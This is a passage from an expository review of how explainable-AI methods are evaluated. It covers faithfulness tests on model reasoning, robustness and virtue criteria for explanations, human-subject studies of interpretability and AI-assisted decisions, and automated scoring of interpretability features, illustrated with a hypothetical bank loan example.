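A different test is to change the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Nauta and colleagues describe such a check for any explanation built into a model. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer usually changed on some tasks and hardly ever on others. If the answer never changes, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. If it does change, the model used the reasoning, but something the reasoning doesn't mention may still have influenced what the model wrote.

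### Robust explanations

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that we should trust an explanation only if it is robust in two ways. Each explanation method must be robust by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Several robust methods with the same goal must also agree.

The first half of the condition on a single method says that, for any two input-output pairs z₁ and z₂,

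if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

Here X(z) is the explanation of z, d′ measures how different two cases are, and d measures how different two explanations are. The tolerances ε and δ depend on the context. Schuster and Boge add the second half because a method that gives everything the same explanation would satisfy the first. They count the saliency maps that changed little under randomisation as violating the second half, because very different networks produced maps that were too alike.

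Agreement between methods is useful evidence if they are prone to different errors. LIME samples at random, for example, while gradient methods don't. But if several methods replace missing features with zeros, they may all misjudge what a feature does for real applicants. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and that nobody has yet measured how often explanations that meet their criteria are right.

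They also say that consistency is generally the only way available to make explanations more trustworthy, because we lack a ground truth. That goes too far, because the bank can still rerun its network with £1,000 less debt. If an explanation predicts the wrong result for that rerun, it is false even if five methods agree on it.

### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their criteria from the qualities that philosophers of science have thought good explanations share, such as accuracy, simplicity, and the ability to unify different phenomena. Another is that an explanation should be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. If an explanation would fit the evidence equally well with "debt" replaced by "postcode", the evidence gives us little reason to accept either version.

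The framework is meant for mechanistic interpretability, where it could help researchers choose between circuits that pass the same tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use it to compare research methods. They think well of compact proofs, which use an account of how a network works to prove, in relatively few steps, that it performs at or above a certain level. This is a demanding test because a wrong account won't produce a valid short proof.

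Simplicity is a less reliable guide to what a particular network does, because training doesn't necessarily produce the simplest mechanism. If a network does the same calculation in two separate parts, an explanation that includes only one part is simpler but less accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the field needs a clearer definition of simplicity.

### Fixing the purpose first

Freiesleben and König think researchers should decide what an explanation is for before measuring how good it is. They complain that many researchers introduce a method with no clear purpose, invent a benchmark that suits it, and claim it beats methods designed for something else. The right test of a debugging method is whether it helps developers find more bugs, while a method for estimating some quantity should be judged by how accurately and efficiently it does so.

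Purposes can also conflict. Suppose the bank would have approved an applicant if she had been ten years younger. This explanation is useless as advice, because she can't become younger, but she needs it if she wants to challenge the decision as age discrimination. More generally, Sokol and Vogt say that evaluations often produce contradictory results, partly because researchers ignore the setting. They recommend testing the calculation behind an explanation separately from its presentation, then testing the whole system where people will use it.

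Freiesleben and König go further and call it a misconception that XAI methods can be wrong. In their view, a method correctly describes whatever its formula describes, and the mistake is to read more into it. This is a fair view of the formula for a Shapley value, but applicants receive their explanations in letters. A letter that tells an applicant "we refused you because of your debt" is false if changing her debt could never have affected the decision.

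Their demand for a purpose is right for most tests, because the purpose determines which claim the explanation makes. Once the claim is clear, though, its truth depends only on the network. Some tests also don't require specifying a purpose. If a method's output never depends on the network, one can reject the method for every purpose that involves learning about the network.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Since no simplified explanation is right everywhere, one more counterexample doesn't show whether an explanation is good enough to use. They want researchers to say how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, suppose the bank has written to 500 applicants to say that owing £1,000 less would have reversed its decision. It can rerun the network on all 500 with the lower debt.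 If 485 decisions change, 97 per cent of the letters were true, and the bank can correct the other 15.

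## How can one test whether people can interpret a system?

Even after the bank has checked its letters against its network and corrected the false ones, applicants may misread the letters, and loan officers may follow the network when it is wrong. To find out whether this happens, the bank has to experiment on people as well as on the network.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it. They proposed testing it at three levels, which differ in the resources they require and in what a good result shows.

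In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who will use a system do their real job with it. The bank would have loan officers decide real applications, some with explanations and some without, and would then count the mistakes in each group. This takes up experts' time, and the bank would wait years to learn who repaid. However, a good result is direct evidence that the explanations help with this job, though not with any other. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people, because a network's explanation might help an officer less than a colleague's note would.

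A human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay people. For example, volunteers might predict an imaginary lender's decisions. Researchers can recruit more people for less money and control details such as how long each person has. They can draw general conclusions, such as which kind of explanation people grasp fastest. But to conclude that loan officers would benefit too, they have to assume that the simple task keeps whatever makes the real one difficult.

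A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree. This is cheap and needs no ethical approval. But a shallower tree is evidence of better interpretability only if studies with people have already shown that shallower trees are easier to understand. As of 2017, researchers had not established which proxies suit which real tasks.

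*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reported that researchers who explain language-processing systems rarely did application-grounded evaluations, because these evaluations take so long and each applies to only one use. The paper also uses "functionally-grounded" for tests of how well an explanation reflects the model, which is different from measuring a proxy for human understanding.

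### Four things to measure

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. A loan officer who knows the points rule should predict a score of 38 for an income of £50,000 and debts of £16,000. In counterfactual simulation, she works out how a given change to the input would affect the output, or which change to the input would produce the output she wants. Researchers can also measure whether she notices the model's errors, and whether she makes better decisions with its help than without it.

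Someone can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a clerk types a school caretaker's income as £500,000 instead of £50,000 on a loan application. One officer can simulate the model, so they add up the points, correctly get 488, and approve the loan without noticing the error. Another can't simulate the model but catches the error because they doubt that a caretaker earns that much. Both might do equally well on ordinary applications by accepting whatever the model recommends.

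Many studies ask people for their opinions of a system rather than testing whether they understand it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of user studies whose questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. A participant can rate a system highly on all of these without having understood anything about it correctly.

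### A clear model of apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether short, transparent models help people. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

Some participants got a model that predicted apartment prices from two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others got a model with eight features. Half of each group saw the numbers inside the model, and the rest saw only its predictions. The two models made the same rounded predictions for every ordinary apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour on those apartments came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants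 guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who were shown how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing their model's predictions. They said they were slightly more confident in their model than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box, but they followed their own model's predictions no more closely. Following them more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people adjusting its predictions.

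The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models overpriced it because they didn't account for how unusual that combination is. People who could see inside a model stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they met the model. The researchers could then measure how far the model's prediction m moved someone from an initial estimate u₁ to a final estimate u₂:

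weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. Again, people gave the transparent two-feature model no more weight than the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing inside a model didn't make them worse at correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had noticed the unusual apartments while making their own estimates.

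The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and some participants were warned that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw inside the model again corrected it less than people who didn't. With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely cause is information overload. Distraction might be a better explanation, since the model in the last experiment had only two features. People may have checked the sum instead of looking at the apartment. The warning doesn't show which explanation is right, because people were told exactly what to look at, which would have helped in either case.

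Transparency can still help people find errors. The researchers themselves chose the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the model's numbers and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. An engineer who searches a model for weaknesses needs its internals, but someone using the model to judge a single case may do better without seeing them. The experiments covered only lay people, linear models and one kind of task.

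### Do explanations help people predict a model?

The apartment experiments compared models that people could read with models they couldn't. Post-hoc explanations are supposed to help people understand models that nobody can read. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of post-hoc explanation on two neural networks, using 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

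Two of the five methods were LIME and Anchor. Anchor looks for a rule such as "if this word is present, the prediction will almost certainly be positive". The third method edited the input step by step until the prediction changed. The fourth showed a similar example, called a prototype, and the fifth combined the other four.

In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the network's output on the same new inputs again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and the network's output and predicted its output on an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong predictions by the network so that students couldn't succeed just by judging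 the film reviews correctly.

Only two improvements were statistically clear. LIME raised accuracy on the personal records by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of 71 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 20 points), and prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by about 10 points from 63 per cent (about 1 to 18 points). These results need caution because Hase and Bansal reported 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the usual threshold by luck if no method helped. Because the intervals are wide, some of the other methods may also have helped without the experiment detecting it.

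An explanation can be correct and still not help people predict what a system will do. In one example, the network classified a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the presence of "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that classification. An edited version began "A teary film" and had two other word changes. Students had to predict whether the network would classify the edited version as negative, which it did. But Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so nobody could infer from it how the network would classify a review without the word. After seeing explanations of various kinds for this review, students gave the right answer in 7 of 13 responses.

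Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted success. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The combined explanations were among the best rated but produced no clear improvement.

### Deciding with a system's help

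People can make good use of a model's advice without being able to predict its every output. Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that gets people to accept such a system's advice will improve their accuracy, whether or not they understand the system.

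Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the test questions.

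People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

The two effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loans and is right about 80 of them. The table shows how many of its recommendations officers accept.

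| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 72 + 10 = 82 |
| With explanations | 74 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 74 + 8 = 82 |

The total doesn't show whether someone gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one or a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which could matter a great deal if the mistakes are serious. Researchers can distinguish these cases by recording people's decisions before and after they see the advice, as *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does with people who watch for attacks on drones.

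*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) helps explain why results differ between tasks. It reanalyses two earlier experiments to measure how much useful information an explanation adds to what people already use. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to spot deceptive texts. But when people judged whether a text was positive, the explanations offered little that they hadn't already taken into account. This makes sense, since someone who has read that a beer is "awful" learns nothing more about the beer when a program highlights the word.

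*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and performance. Pooling results across studies doesn't necessarily resolve this inconsistency. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis of people working with AI, includes ten studies in which participants received feedback on their performance. Some of those studies used explanations and others didn't, but their tasks also varied, from screening baggage to predicting basketball games, so differences in their results could come from the tasks instead of the explanations.

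### Explanations that only seem informative

"We refused your application because your score was below the score we require" has the form of an explanation and may reassure the applicant, but she learns nothing from it that she couldn't infer from the refusal. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence, without judging what each one contained. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the kinds of help they liked and trusted least. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent explanations led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong.

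People don't accept every meaningless explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI* describes a study of 60 people in which such explanations made it harder for them to judge how well a system was performing. Someone who misjudges a system may ignore its good advice.

Studies from 2026 continue to find that explanations increase trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), people trusted an AI code reviewer more when it gave full explanations than when it gave none. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people viewed graphics that explained an AI's decisions, with and without text written by a language model. The text increased both their trust and their sense of understanding, which seemed to account for part of the increase in trust. But people can feel that they understand a fluent explanation that is false, so to test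 whether they understand the AI, researchers would have to ask them to make predictions about it.

Researchers can also include a sham explanation as a control. The bank could send some volunteers the explanation of another applicant's refusal, edited to fit the case. If volunteers rate it as highly as the real explanation, the ratings measure their response to receiving an explanation rather than to its content.

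Some remedies make people think before they defer to a model. Afroogh and colleagues suggest asking users why the recommendation might be wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest having users make their own prediction before they see the model's, as in their third experiment.

### Must an explanation be faithful to be useful?

Some researchers think this worry gives too much importance to what happens inside the model. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe a constructivist view. On this view, people can understand reality only through their own mental constructions, so a good explanation conforms to human understanding. A constructivist can fairly object that a faithful explanation is useless to an applicant who can't understand it.

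Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, applied this view to fake product reviews. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fakes. Many trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted long or promotional ones. The researchers then prompted ChatGPT to classify a review and justify its verdict with such cues. They state that the prompt wasn't meant to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. In another prompt, they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language".

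Next, 166 people compared these written explanations with a display that highlighted words in the review. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the written explanations, the average rating was 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. Ratings for understandability and satisfaction were almost perfectly correlated, so people may have been expressing one overall preference.

The clear preference isn't evidence that anyone understood the classifier better. For one item on understandability, people had to judge which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, but they had no way to check. The two explanations also described different systems, since the highlighted words came from a separate classifier. ChatGPT classified every review in the study correctly, so the study couldn't show whether people would also believe a well-written justification of a wrong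 verdict.

Naveed and colleagues acknowledge the danger and call it a "double bind". An explanation may be faithful to the model but unintelligible to the people who need it, or intelligible but with no guarantee that it describes what the model did. This is because it has to fit both what caused the system's output and the world in which people make decisions. Their highlighted words are a doubtful example of a faithful explanation, though. They were produced by layer-wise relevance propagation, and Mattioli and colleagues observe that the method's inventors justified it mostly by how good its pictures looked.

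Naveed and colleagues propose judging an explanation both by whether people can use it to understand and check the system's decision, and by whether it connects the decision to evidence they can assess. Using both standards is better than using either alone, but sometimes no single explanation can meet both. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a review as fake because of its date, and the review also contradicts itself. The contradiction is a good reason to think the review is fake, but it isn't why the classifier labeled it that way. To avoid misleading people, the system would have to present the date as the basis for its decision and the contradiction as separate evidence.

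An explanation must work for its audience, as the constructivist says, but whether it works can depend on whether it is true. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debt, when its network relied on her postcode, she may understand the explanation perfectly, pay off the debt, and be refused again. An explanation can be both faithful and intelligible, as the points rule is, but this becomes harder in practice as models grow more complex.

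### When a language model stands in for the person

A sparse autoencoder can extract many thousands of features from a language model, too many to test each one on people, so researchers often automate the scoring. One language model is given texts in which a feature is highly active and writes a short description of the feature. Another receives only the description and some new texts, and predicts how active the feature will be at each word. A program then compares the predictions with the real activations, for example by calculating their correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

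Suppose a feature responds to words for borrowed money, and we compare two descriptions of it.

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "words about money" | Predicted from "words for borrowed money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| debt | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| wage | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.58 | 1 |

The score depends on the choice of texts. If none of them contained "wage", both descriptions would score 1, and nobody would notice that "words about money" is too broad.

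This is forward simulation with a particular language model in place of the person. It measures how well that model can predict a feature's activations from a description, so it belongs at Doshi-Velez and Kim's functionally-grounded level. A high score is evidence that people can interpret the feature only if someone has shown that people succeed with the same descriptions that language models do. A language model could make good use of a description that includes three pages of exceptions, or one that uses terms from organic chemistry, while most people couldn't.

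Researchers can give people a sample of the descriptions and texts that the language model received, and check whether the descriptions that score best with the model also help people most. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, they should compare the predictions people make with the descriptions to those they make from examples alone, since the examples may be enough.

Passing this test would show only that people can tell when a feature is active. They might not know how later layers use it, or be able to combine thousands of these descriptions to predict the network's output. A high score also does not show that the network learned the feature, since Heap and colleagues found that features from networks with random weights often scored about as well. Automated scoring is still an easy way to choose which descriptions to test on people.
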